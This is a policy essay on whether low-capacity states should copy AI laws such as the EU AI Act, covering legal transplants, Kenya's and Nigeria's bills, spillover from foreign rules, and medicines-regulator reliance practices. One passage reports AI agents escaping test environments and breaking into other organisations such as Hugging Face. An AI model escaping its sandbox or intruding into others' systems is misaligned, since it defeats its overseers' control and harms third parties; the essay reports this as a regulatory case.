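In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard tested what happens to borrowed law. They separated 49 countries into those that had developed their own formal legal systems and those that had received one from abroad. They then divided the receiving countries by whether they had either adapted the foreign law, as Japan did with French and German codes in the nineteenth century, or had a population that already knew its basic principles. They measured how well the law worked in each country by combining ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break its contracts.

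Countries that received foreign law without such preparation had much less effective legal institutions, and were poorer as a result. This "transplant effect" mattered more than whether the law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian tradition. The proposed explanation is that law works when people find it useful enough to go to court over, which creates demand for good judges. Lawyers who don't understand why a rule exists also struggle to apply it to new cases.

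The study covers whole legal systems, many of which colonial powers imposed by force. A comparison of 49 countries cannot fully separate the effect of how a country received its law from the other effects of colonisation. For a single AI statute, the finding is best read as a prediction that states that adapt a foreign text to their own courts and offices will do better than states that copy it.

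Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock offer a different explanation in *Building State Capability* (2017), which they call isomorphic mimicry. The term comes partly from biology. Predators avoid the harmless scarlet kingsnake because its coloured bands resemble those of the venomous coral snake. A government agency can likewise survive by looking like a successful agency abroad, with the same statute, job titles and organisation chart, while doing little of the work. Donors and ministers reward the appearance because they can check it easily. Officials then gain little from the slow, risky work of making the agency function, and the response to each failure is another law.

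Andrews and his co-authors also warn against "premature load bearing". If a government gives a new agency far more work than it can do, the staff learn to ignore most of it, and the agency may end up weaker than if it had started with one small task. For a new AI office with three employees, this is probably a greater danger than mimicry.

The two theories point to different remedies. If a law fails because of the transplant effect, better adaptation should help. If it fails because of mimicry, even a well-adapted law will go unused, because the minister has already received credit for passing it. Donors would then have to reward something harder to fake, such as the number of wrongful refusals that reviewers overturn. An agency may also do nothing because it is a year old or has no budget, so failure alone does not establish mimicry. That diagnosis needs evidence that someone rewards passing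 the law and that performance stays flat over several years.

### The record of copied data-protection laws

Data protection is the closest precedent for AI, and several countries that copied data protection laws ended up with regulators that could not do the job. Kenya passed its law in 2019, and according to ITIF, its regulator later reported a 76 per cent shortfall in the resources needed for its 2022 to 2025 plan. Egypt, which now has a perfect score for policy capacity in the AI readiness index, passed its law in 2020 but still had no data protection authority in 2022.

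In 2022, Cape Verde's data protection authority approved more than 1,300 transfers of personal data abroad and imposed no fines. This probably reflects the older European rules on which Cape Verde modelled its first data protection law in 2001, rather than the GDPR, which ITIF blames. Under those older rules, regulators approved many transfers one by one. The GDPR dropped that requirement for companies that use standard contract clauses, so officials in Cape Verde seem to have kept doing work that Europe had largely abolished. Copied AI laws could become outdated in the same way. A state that copied the AI Act's 2024 timetable would now be imposing duties on high-risk systems earlier than the EU itself, which has agreed to postpone them.

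These cases come from an organisation that wanted to show that copying fails, so they can't be used to estimate how common failure is. A lack of fines is also ambiguous, because a regulator may get results with warnings. *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries* (Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić, 2026) gives a counterexample from Nigeria, where the regulator fined a major commercial bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024 under the country's 2023 data protection act.

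Kenya's government began its national identity scheme, Huduma Namba, before the country had a data protection law, and the High Court suspended it over privacy. When the government pressed on with the identity cards, the court ruled in 2021 that it should first have carried out a data protection impact assessment, a requirement that Kenya's 2019 data protection law had copied from the GDPR. So an imported clause stopped a large government project even though the regulator had a fraction of its planned budget. The clause worked because campaigners could take it to an existing court with independent judges, who needed no technical staff to see that the required assessment was missing.

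### What one European duty presupposes

Conformity assessment, one of the AI Act's central duties, depends on far more than a court. It is the check a company must complete before it sells a high-risk system in the EU. For most high-risk uses, including decisions about public benefits, the company does the check itself. It tests the system against requirements on accuracy, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, writes up the results, signs a declaration and enters the system in a database. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside auditor, as does AI in products that already need one, such as medical devices.

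The value of this duty depends on the people who check and enforce what the company signs. It looks inexpensive to copy because the company does the work.

| Institution | What it does in the EU | What its absence would mean for the benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies | Turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests | The company chooses its own tests |
| Authorised representative | Answers inside the EU for a company based elsewhere | Officials have nobody local to send a legal notice to |
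| Notified bodies (the outside auditors) | Assess some biometric systems and AI in regulated products | Nothing for benefits, but hospitals have no local auditor |
| Accreditation body and notifying authority | Check that auditors are competent and independent | Anyone can sell a certificate |
| EU database | Lists high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use | Applicants cannot look up which systems judge them |
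| Market surveillance authority | Demands files, tests systems, orders withdrawals and imposes fines | Nobody reads the declaration |
| Laboratories and technical experts | Repeat the company's tests | Officials take the claimed error rate on trust |
| Data protection and equality bodies | Obtain documents when someone's rights are at stake | Complaints go back to the ministry that refused the benefit |
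| Courts | Hear appeals by companies and by people refused a service | Neither fines nor refusals get an independent check |

Above all of these sits the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the general-purpose model that the benefit system may run on.

The EU's AI Act relies largely on auditors, accreditation bodies and market inspectors that already existed under product-safety law. Even so, the EU was not ready. The European standards bodies fell so far behind that the missing standards became a main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. A low-capacity state that copies those duties gets companies' signed declarations of compliance and perhaps a court, but without inspectors to check the declarations, a careless company can sign as easily as a careful one.

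### How far the AI Act has spread

Fewer states have followed the AI Act than followed the GDPR. In August 2025 ITIF listed 21 countries outside the EU that had adopted or proposed EU-style digital rules. It named three that had modelled an AI law on the Act: Peru, which had enacted one, and Brazil and Turkey, which had drafts. Anda Bologa of CEPA, another Washington think tank, found that besides Peru, which already had laws, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The Canadian bill died when parliament closed its session in January 2025. Norway is adopting the Act because it belongs to the European Economic Area, which routinely takes on EU single-market law.

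The number of countries that have copied the EU's AI Act depends on what counts as a copy. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, shares the Act's vocabulary of risk and transparency, but it does not require an audit before launch and caps fines at 30 million won (about €21,000). Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed laws in late 2025 that sort AI systems by risk. Mwanaspoti's *Kenya plans powerful watchdog to police AI systems use* reported in 2026 that none of Africa's 55 countries had a dedicated AI law.

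Bologa gives several explanations for the slow spread. The Act combines product audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute that even European lawyers find hard to follow. Its costs also come early, since a start-up must document its system before selling it. While nearly every government agrees that privacy needs protecting, many expect more good than harm from AI. The lack of a reward like an adequacy decision probably matters as much as any of these. Almada (2026), in *The EU AI Act in a global perspective*, doubts that the Act will become a global "gold standard" and argues that for most countries, copying it may be neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with local concerns.

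### Peru, Kenya and Nigeria

Peru enacted its AI law in July 2023, a year before the EU's was final, so it can only have followed the European drafts. The short law classes systems by risk and calls for transparency and human oversight, but the regulation listing banned and high-risk uses came only in September 2025. The digital government secretariat in the prime minister's office is responsible for both supervising and promoting AI. Bologa counted a second AI law and 17 further bills from members of congress, and reports that analysts doubt the country has the oversight to enforce any of this legislation. That is close to what Andrews and his co-authors would predict, although it is too early to tell whether the regulation will fail.

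Kenya went the other way and stopped. Senator Karen Nyamu's bill, published in February 2026, would have created an independent AI Commissioner with powers to inspect and fine. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, lists what this one office would have had to do:

- assess the risks of AI systems across the whole economy;
- keep a public register of high-risk systems;
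- audit systems already on the market;
- run supervised trials for new products;
- teach the public about AI;
- investigate complaints.

Parliamentary allocations and voluntary donations would have funded the office. The EU divides comparable work among the institutions in the table and 27 governments. Latif compares the office with Kenya's central bank, which supervises a single sector on an annual budget of billions of shillings.

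The bill also copied the AI Act's structure without the parts that make it precise. It named whole sectors as high-risk, including agriculture, education and finance, whereas the EU lists particular uses, such as scoring exams or assessing a person's credit. *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya’s Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, criticises the bill for giving no criteria for assigning systems to the risk classes. Kenyan phone lenders already use software to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Latif points out that until the Commissioner had written further regulations, a person refused a loan could not have known whether the right to an explanation applied.

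Latif's most serious objection is that the bill did not cover the companies that build the models. A Kenyan bank that used a foreign model to score customers would have had to meet every high-risk duty, while the model's developer would have had no duties under the bill. If a diagnostic system built on an American model had injured a patient, the hospital would have been liable and the developer would not. The penalties would also have hurt local firms more. The highest fixed fine was 5 million shillings, roughly $40,000, with up to two years in prison. That could have closed a Nairobi start-up but would have mattered little to a developer in California, even if the bill had applied to one.

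*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October 2026. The committee thought the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry of small firms. In early December, it recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and wait for a national AI policy before legislating, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026). The recommendation is not a vote of the full Senate, but it leaves the bill with poor prospects. Mimicry alone does not explain this outcome, since it would have led parliament to pass the bill. Kenyans still have some protection against automated decisions under the data protection law that the country copied from Europe seven years ago.

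Nigeria has put its AI rules inside a wider bill on electronic transactions and government services, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill. Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's committee on technology, said in July 2026 that the bill was at third reading and would become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It had apparently not become law by early December. Salisu described "about four or five" categories of AI systems, each with different requirements. The drafters have amended the bill to match the UN convention on cybercrime, so the EU isn't its only source. Unlike Kenya's bill, it covers service providers based abroad as well as domestic ones, at least on paper.

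Some such rule is needed. Godwin Agaba Ochube argues in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), an opinion piece, that the 2023 data protection act covers what happens to people's data but mostly not the discriminatory decisions a system makes with it. The Nigerian lawyers questioned by Okoro and colleagues had little confidence in the country's institutions and wanted rules adapted to local conditions rather than foreign frameworks adopted directly. The sample was small, with 27 volunteers from a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers and seven more in a discussion group, and most of the answers date from the first half of 2024. Still, the findings suggest that the people who would have to use a copied law share the doubts of those who study legal transplants.

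### The case for refusing imported rules

ITIF calls the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the EU uses its market to push its rules on states that had no say in writing them, and that poorer countries reasonably want less strict regulation than rich ones. It adds that compliance costs hurt small local firms most, while large foreign companies can absorb them, and that the states that copy the rules cannot enforce them. ITIF concludes that these states should reject wholesale copying, build flexible frameworks of their own and cooperate regionally.

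It is hard to dispute that most of the world had no part in writing European regulatory models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) summarises a literature that raises this concern and also worries that these models fit badly with other countries' norms, economies and enforcement capacity. The claim that the EU pressures other countries to adopt its rules is plausible for the GDPR, because the Commission alone decides who gets an adequacy decision, but the AI Act gives the EU no such power over other states. ITIF itself reports that India and South Africa have chosen not to follow the Act.

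The economic evidence is weaker than it looks. ITIF says that restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's output by 9.1 per cent between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR took effect only in May 2018, and South Africa's own data law in 2020, so copying the GDPR cannot have caused the loss. South Africa's economy also grew in those years, so the figure must be an estimate of how much larger it would otherwise have been. Other estimates come from companies with a stake in the matter, including Meta's that its virtual world, the metaverse, could add almost 2.5 per cent to Indonesia's GDP. In Brazil, 17 Western firms selling privacy technology arrived in 2021 to compete with four local ones. That shows who won the new business, but there might have been much less of it without the privacy law.

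The burden on local firms is nevertheless a serious problem. The Standard's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill should encourage innovation, not suffocate it* describes a hypothetical university student who writes a small program with AI and becomes subject to duties designed for billion-dollar companies. In a country that imports its general-purpose models, the developers the law can easily reach are mostly people like that student. ITIF's complaint about enforcement weakens its complaint about the burden on firms, because a rule that nobody enforces costs a careless firm very little. The rule still costs the firms that obey it, so small, honest firms are the worst off.

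Some governments have their own objections to adopting other countries' caution about AI. At the UN in September 2026, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivered a statement saying the country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that slowing the most advanced AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access. President Javier Milei promised that Argentina would not regulate AI pre-emptively.

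The governments behind these speeches are open to some AI rules. Dar said that Pakistan takes the calls for a slower pace seriously. He objected to who would control access, which has little to do with whether a Pakistani hospital should report a dangerous error. Nigeria's parliament was working on its own risk categories two months before Shettima spoke. Barbados asked for rules that every state has had the chance to shape, and Turkey, which has drafted an AI law on the European pattern, asked for a UN convention. Gatekeeping is a real danger where rules decide which countries may obtain advanced models or chips, but it is a much weaker argument against duties that a government places on its own ministries and banks.

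### Copying selectively

Most of the objections apply to copying a whole law, but a government can copy only parts of one. South Korea kept the European idea of high-risk systems, dropped the compulsory audit and added duties of disclosure and accountability for foreign companies that serve Korean users in sensitive areas. Latif recommends the principle behind those duties for countries that buy rather than build AI. Enacting it would cost Kenya little, but developers might not comply, because Kenya is a much smaller customer than South Korea.

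Borrowed definitions are useful even in a country that lacks the institutions to support them. If a small state defines a high-risk system as the EU does, its officials can use European guidance, and a vendor that sells in both places can submit documents it has already written. This eases trade a little and saves staff time. The definitions need a date or a clause that lets an official update them, or the country will end up like Cape Verde, with a rule copied from a law that has since changed.

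Civil remedies are another candidate, as the Huduma Namba case suggests. Latif notes that Kenya's bill relied on criminal penalties and gave a person wrongly refused a loan no right to damages, so enforcement depended entirely on the Commissioner. A right to sue moves some of the enforcement to courts and the people harmed. Europe is a less complete model than Latif implies, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025. However, the EU's revised rules on defective products cover software. Courts can also be slow, and a person who has just lost a disability benefit may not be able to pay a lawyer. An ombudsman with the power to reopen cases would probably help such people more.

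Countries can also copy rules from outside Europe, including ones that are not statutes. Latif wants Kenyan public bodies to publish registers of the AI systems they use, modelled on Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which binds only the federal government's own departments. A regulator that already keeps a spreadsheet of such systems would need to do little more than put it online, with a contact for people whose applications have been refused. The ministry could publish its own entry before the benefit contract starts, and applicants, journalists and lawyers could use it the same day.

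## Relying on rules that developers already follow abroad

A public register takes a decision and some staff time, but a government can also pass nothing, on the theory that other countries' rules already reach its people. If a developer makes its model safer to comply with EU or California rules and then sells that model everywhere, a clinic in Fiji gets the safer model too. Spillover protection is the protection that residents of one state get because developers obey another state's rules. It works through companies' choices, so no parliament has to copy the AI Act.

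The argument for relying on it has three premises:

1. Developers sell the same product in every country, because a separate version for each market would cost more than it saved.
2. Large markets have safety rules for that product and enforce them.
3. The regulators in those markets weigh the harms that matter here.

If all three premises hold, people in a state without AI rules are about as safe as Europeans, and a local law would add costs but little protection. The benefit system is a useful test case because it contains two products, a general-purpose model and the application a vendor built on it. The premises are much more likely to hold for the model than for the application.

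### One product for every market

Anu Bradford, the law professor who named the Brussels Effect, calls the condition in the first premise non-divisibility. Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that a product is non-divisible when a firm cannot separate its EU supply from its supply to other markets, or when separating them would cost more than applying the EU standard everywhere.

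The GDPR gave companies a fairly strong reason to apply one standard everywhere. They had to rebuild the systems that record consent and that store and process personal data. According to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, once companies had rebuilt these systems, they had no economic reason to keep a weaker one running for people outside Europe. An AI company can release the same trained model in every country but vary the documents that come with it, giving European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. The second set of documents costs little because the company has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

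The ministry therefore can't count on EU rules to cover the application it buys. Much of what EU law will require for a benefit system consists of tests, technical files and instructions for human oversight. The vendor could supply all of these to an agency in Germany and give the ministry only paid access to the system. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, thinks developers of the most advanced models could be steered towards writing one set of documents that any regulator can read, but only if the EU sets a common format that makes this cheaper than writing several.

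The reply to the divisibility argument is that the safety measures in the EU's 2025 code of practice apply to the model itself, an argument Schwab and colleagues cite from Iradukunda. The voluntary code shows developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with a nerve agent would have to train and maintain a second, less safe model to give Kenyans less protection than Germans. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children also depends on its training data and safety tuning, which are the same wherever people use it.

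This is convincing for safeguards that developers build in by training, although only for companies that follow the code. Other safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers, are separate from the model, so a company could switch them off country by country. It would have little reason to, since a criminal in Paris could then avoid them by pretending to be in Lagos. It is easier to limit who can use a model. In June 2026 the US government issued an export directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

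There is little evidence of what companies do. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, which found that nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. But a company can mention a law without extending its protections to customers elsewhere. The same article notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU rules by making Europe-only versions of their products.

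CSIS also doubts that the EU is responsible for the practices developers share. It argues that American state laws, the EU code and the companies' own safety policies resemble one another because the same companies and experts helped shape them all. If so, developers might keep up much of the protection even if EU law disappeared, though nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

### Whether the large markets enforce their rules

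The EU's duties for high-risk systems, which would cover automated benefit decisions, do not yet apply. The amendment that postponed them became law on 27 July 2026, days before they were due to start, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A state that had counted on them lost 16 months of protection and had no vote on the delay. The duties for general-purpose models started on time, although artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

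| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Apply to new models since August 2025; the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| EU bans on particular uses | Eight in force since February 2025; a ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, since December 2026 |
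| California and New York laws on advanced models | Signed in 2025; developers must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks, but outside testing is optional |
| Illinois law on advanced models | Approved in 2026; outside evaluation is compulsory |

The Commission's AI Office can now test AI models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

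The first hard case under the EU AI Act concerns two incidents from the summer, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and testing before release. The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, but its spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the lawyers are right, EU law leaves a gap at the stage when these incidents happened, and anyone outside the EU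 who relies on its law has the same gap.

Four months without a fine proves little, since a company may comply to avoid one. A more serious weakness is that the EU mostly has to rely on what developers report about themselves. Signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), say the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

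American law is narrower than the EU's and less secure. The California and New York laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of that amount of computation. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often don't disclose how much computation they used. The federal government also opposes state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court, and the White House has asked Congress to override them.

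Few other countries could take over if the EU and the American states relaxed their rules. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models but have some influence as markets or rule-makers. Half of them had no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force.

### Whether foreign regulators weigh the harms that matter here

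When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escaped agents, it asked how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. It is proper for a European regulator to ask about effects on the EU, but no official was asking on behalf of Nauru.

The difference matters most when a regulator decides whether to tolerate a risky release. Many people in AI governance argue that some harmful models will get out regardless of the rules, so societies should become more resilient, with better cyber defences, hospitals and emergency services. A country with these protections can accept riskier releases, but the models will also reach countries without them.

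Suppose criminals use a newly released model to attack 100 hospitals in each of two countries (the numbers here are invented). In the first, defences stop 95 of the attacks, and each of the other five shuts down a hospital's computers for three days, a total of 15 days of disruption. In the second, defences stop 60, and the damage from each of the other 40 takes three weeks to repair, a total of 840 days. A regulator in the first country could reasonably decide that the model's benefits are worth 15 days of disruption, but the second country, which took no part in the decision, would have 56 times as much.

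The real ratio could be much smaller, because attackers may prefer richer victims and a hospital with paper records has less to lose. The 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica's government suggests that at least middle-income countries can still be targets.

Fixed thresholds can also be too high for small countries. American state laws define a catastrophe by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Tuvalu's economy produces well under $100 million a year, so an incident could cause damage equal to a year of its national income and still fall far below the financial threshold. The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider and includes a single death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights.

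Even the EU's wider definition may do little for someone who has lost a disability benefit. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the AI Act protects rights weakly because it borrows its method from product safety, which measures risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. That method works for an exploding battery but less well for harms that build up from many small wrongs, such as when a system keeps asking people with poor literacy for one more form.

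Foreign regulators can also be too strict for other countries' needs. A European regulator might take a medical model off the market because European patients can see a doctor instead. The model might still be worth having where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, but a country that relies on spillover from European rules would lose it too.

Relying on foreign rules makes most sense for catastrophic risks that would cross borders, such as an engineered pandemic or loss of control over an advanced model. Europeans and Californians have nearly as much reason as anyone to prevent these harms, and their governments can regulate the developers. A small state's own rules would achieve almost nothing against them. Relying on foreign rules makes least sense for problems like wrongful refusals in the state's own benefits office.

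### Switzerland

Switzerland could write and enforce its own AI rules, but Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss instrument with provisions on general-purpose AI, and it contains only prohibitions. Experts who reviewed their findings attributed the gap to reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. This is weak evidence of Switzerland's motive, but relying on the Act would make sense.

The EU AI Act binds any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and any foreign company whose system produces output used in the EU. A Swiss firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Munich therefore has to comply. The Act also binds any deployer established in the EU, even when the effects fall elsewhere. Gauci's *The Softer Brussels Effect* gives the example of a financial institution in Milan that uses AI to score borrowers in Latin America. The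 Act does not bind a Swiss canton that uses an AI system only on its own residents, so the canton's protection depends on buying a product that the vendor also sells in the EU.

Relying on foreign rules is a fair bet for Switzerland. It is surrounded almost entirely by EU countries, shares German, French and Italian with them, and buys from vendors that want to sell to all of them. Its regulators, courts and technical universities could notice if the approach failed, and its parliament could then act. A low-capacity state on another continent, whose main language no European customer uses, has few of these advantages. Switzerland shows that relying on foreign rules can be reasonable for a state that keeps the ability to stop, but the weakest states lack that ability.

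### Where the protection ends

Open-weight models are one limit of this approach. Anyone who has downloaded one can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the copies remain even if the AI Office later orders the developer to withdraw the model. The EU code's documentation chapter also doesn't apply to developers who release models under free and open-source licences, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", according to the think tank interface. A vendor that builds a cheap benefit system on a smaller open model may therefore have little documentation to pass on, even if it wants to.

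The other limit is that EU rules don't reach systems that nobody sells or uses in the EU. A regional vendor might build a benefit system for three neighbouring governments, or a lender might write its own scoring software for one country's phone users. The makers of an app that generates fake nude images can avoid the EU's new ban by blocking European visitors and keep operating everywhere else. The Act binds providers for what they put on the EU market, so even a vendor in Milan would apparently escape the high-risk duties if it sold benefit systems only to ministries outside the EU. The Milan bank in Gauci's example would still have to meet its own duties.

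The ministry can check whether it is inside these limits by asking the vendor which model the system runs on, whether the model's developer has signed the EU code, and whether European agencies use the same version. If they do, the vendor can promise in the contract to supply that version with the same safeguards, and to give prompt notice if a European authority orders a change. That promise costs the vendor little, so even a small customer might get it. From December 2027 the ministry could also ask for a copy of the technical file that EU law will require for European customers. If the vendor has no customers in Europe, there may be no such file, and the ministry will have to test the system itself or find someone who can.

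## Relying on another authority's evaluation: how medicines regulators do it

Medicines regulators in small states face the same problem as the ministry whenever they evaluate a new drug. They can't repeat the clinical trials, and many don't have the staff to check a company's full file, so they use the work of a foreign regulator that has already checked it. The practice goes back at least to 1969, when the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a certification scheme for medicines in international trade. A WHO survey found the practice especially common among well-resourced regulators, so poverty isn't the only reason for it.

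### Reliance, recognition and delegation

Under WHO's 2021 good reliance practices, a regulator practises reliance when it gives "significant weight" to an assessment by another regulator or trusted institution, or to other authoritative information, in reaching its own decision. It "remains independent, responsible and accountable" for that decision. Recognition is a more formal kind of reliance, which usually needs a binding legal provision. It means "acceptance of the regulatory decision of another regulator or trusted institution", with no further assessment at home. Two states can also agree to recognise each other's decisions, but they normally have to show first that their systems are equivalent, which takes a lot of time and money.

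Delegation here means giving another body the power to make decisions that take effect in the country without the state having to accept them. WHO doesn't define the term, but it says that a regulator practising reliance is not "out-sourcing its decision-making authority". The EU comes close to delegation with medicines, because some decisions made at European level bind every member state.

Suppose a German agency had tested the benefit system. Under reliance, the three officials would read the German report, work out how far it applied to their own applicants and then decide. Under recognition, a rule would let the ministry use any system Germany had approved, without officials having to read the report. Under delegation, a regional board might approve the system and the ministry would have to accept its decision. If the system then wrongly refused people, a minister who had relied on the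 report would have to explain why she trusted it, while a minister bound by the board could say the decision wasn't hers.

### A drug application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to sell a new diabetes tablet in a small tropical country, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has already assessed it for the EU.

The country's regulator first needs a reference authority, whose work it will use. WHO advises regulators to publish a list of the authorities they trust and the criteria for choosing them, so that officials don't pick a convenient one each time. *Implementation of a Framework for an Abridged Review Using Good Reliance Practices* (Keyter, Salek and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the Gulf Health Council and the national authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel and Thailand. All six used both the EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as references, and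 they generally relied on one agency for each application. Two of the six would not consider a drug if the company had applied to the reference authority more than two years earlier.

Next, the regulator confirms that the tablet is the one the EMA assessed. WHO calls this "sameness" and wants regulators to verify it in every form of reliance. The two products should have the same ingredients, strength, form, manufacturing process, active ingredient suppliers and intended use. All six authorities in the survey required identical ingredients, form and strength, and four also required identical uses, doses and warnings. The company must declare that the product is the same and point out any changes.

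The regulator then has to get the full assessment report, and the process most often fails at this step. The EMA publishes a summary for every drug, but the full version also contains the questions its assessors asked, the company's replies and the commercial details that a public version leaves out. Five of the six authorities wanted the unredacted report. In a South African project described below, companies signed more than 130 letters allowing the regulator to ask foreign agencies for reports directly, but the agencies sent fewer than five. Nearly all the reports that arrived came from the companies, and only 20 to 30 per cent of applications had one.

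Once it has the report, the regulator looks for local differences that could change the conclusion. A tablet that keeps for two years in a Danish pharmacy may not last as long in a hot, humid clinic. Local patients may have other illnesses or take other medicines alongside it. If such a difference matters, WHO expects the manufacturer to supply the evidence. How much else the regulator checks depends on its staff. It can stop after confirming that the product is the same one the other authority evaluated and that it suits local conditions, or it can also review selected parts of the company's data, which is called an abridged review.

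Finally, the regulator makes its own decision. Jordan's medicines regulator, JFDA, does this even when it uses a foreign assessment, and such decisions can differ from the foreign regulator's. When South African assessors relied on foreign reports for 50 new-drug applications, the instructions they approved differed from the reference version on pregnancy and breastfeeding in 42 cases and on who should not take the drug in 37. The instructions for one drug listed 13 extra contraindications. Nobody has checked whether the stricter instructions protected patients or kept useful drugs from them.

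### What the South African studies measured

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority opened in 2018 with a backlog of about 16,000 applications from its predecessor. The predecessor had reviewed every application in full, and its median approval time in 2017 was 1,141 days. The new authority cleared the backlog by December 2022, partly by using abridged reviews.

Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*, compared abridged with full reviews in this project. For new drugs, they analysed the clinical part of the application separately from the manufacturing part, which covers how the company makes the drug and controls its quality. They had 43 abridged and 29 full reviews of the manufacturing part, and 50 abridged and 27 full reviews of the clinical part. For generics, which are copies of existing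 drugs, they had 81 abridged and 72 full reviews.

| Median calendar days | Abridged | Full |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs, manufacturing part: time with the regulator | 91 | 179 |
| New drugs, manufacturing part: total | 125 | 284 |
| New drugs, clinical part: total | 230 | 329 |
| New drugs, from submission to authorisation | 446 | 619 |
| Generics, manufacturing part and equivalence to the original drug: total | 122 | 272 |

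An abridged review halved the time the regulator itself spent on the manufacturing part but cut the time to authorisation by only 28 per cent. Clinical decisions also had to go to an advisory committee that met irregularly and was reluctant to rely on foreign work. The biggest time saving may have come from factory inspections. The regulator estimates that its own inspection takes about six months, while checking another authority's inspection takes two to three hours.

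Danks and colleagues could not assign applications to the two routes at random. An application got an abridged review if the company could supply a foreign report, and assessors said multinationals did this more often and more completely than other firms. Such companies probably also submit tidier files, which may explain some of the difference between the routes. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because assessors who start from someone else's finished report have less to do. The figures for generics are a little less reliable, because the abridged group is reported as larger after exclusions (81) than before them (73). Three of the six researchers worked for the regulator.

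The same group later calculated the costs from assessors' payment claims for 188 of these applications (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2025, *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority*). Reviewing the manufacturing part of a new-drug application took a median of 19.4 hours and cost $636 in an abridged review, compared with 60.5 hours and $2,773 in a full one. For generics, it took 24.6 hours and cost $855 in an abridged review, compared with 84.7 hours and $4,602 in a full one.

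They report that the regulator saved $277,413, which is the total cost of 85 full reviews ($358,270) minus the total cost of 103 abridged ones ($80,857). That difference doesn't measure the saving, because the numbers of reviews differ. If the regulator had done full reviews in those 103 cases at the same average cost, it would have spent about $350,000 more. That would pay for about two and a half years of the laboratory tests it runs on medicines already on sale, which it budgeted at $135,000 for 2023/24.

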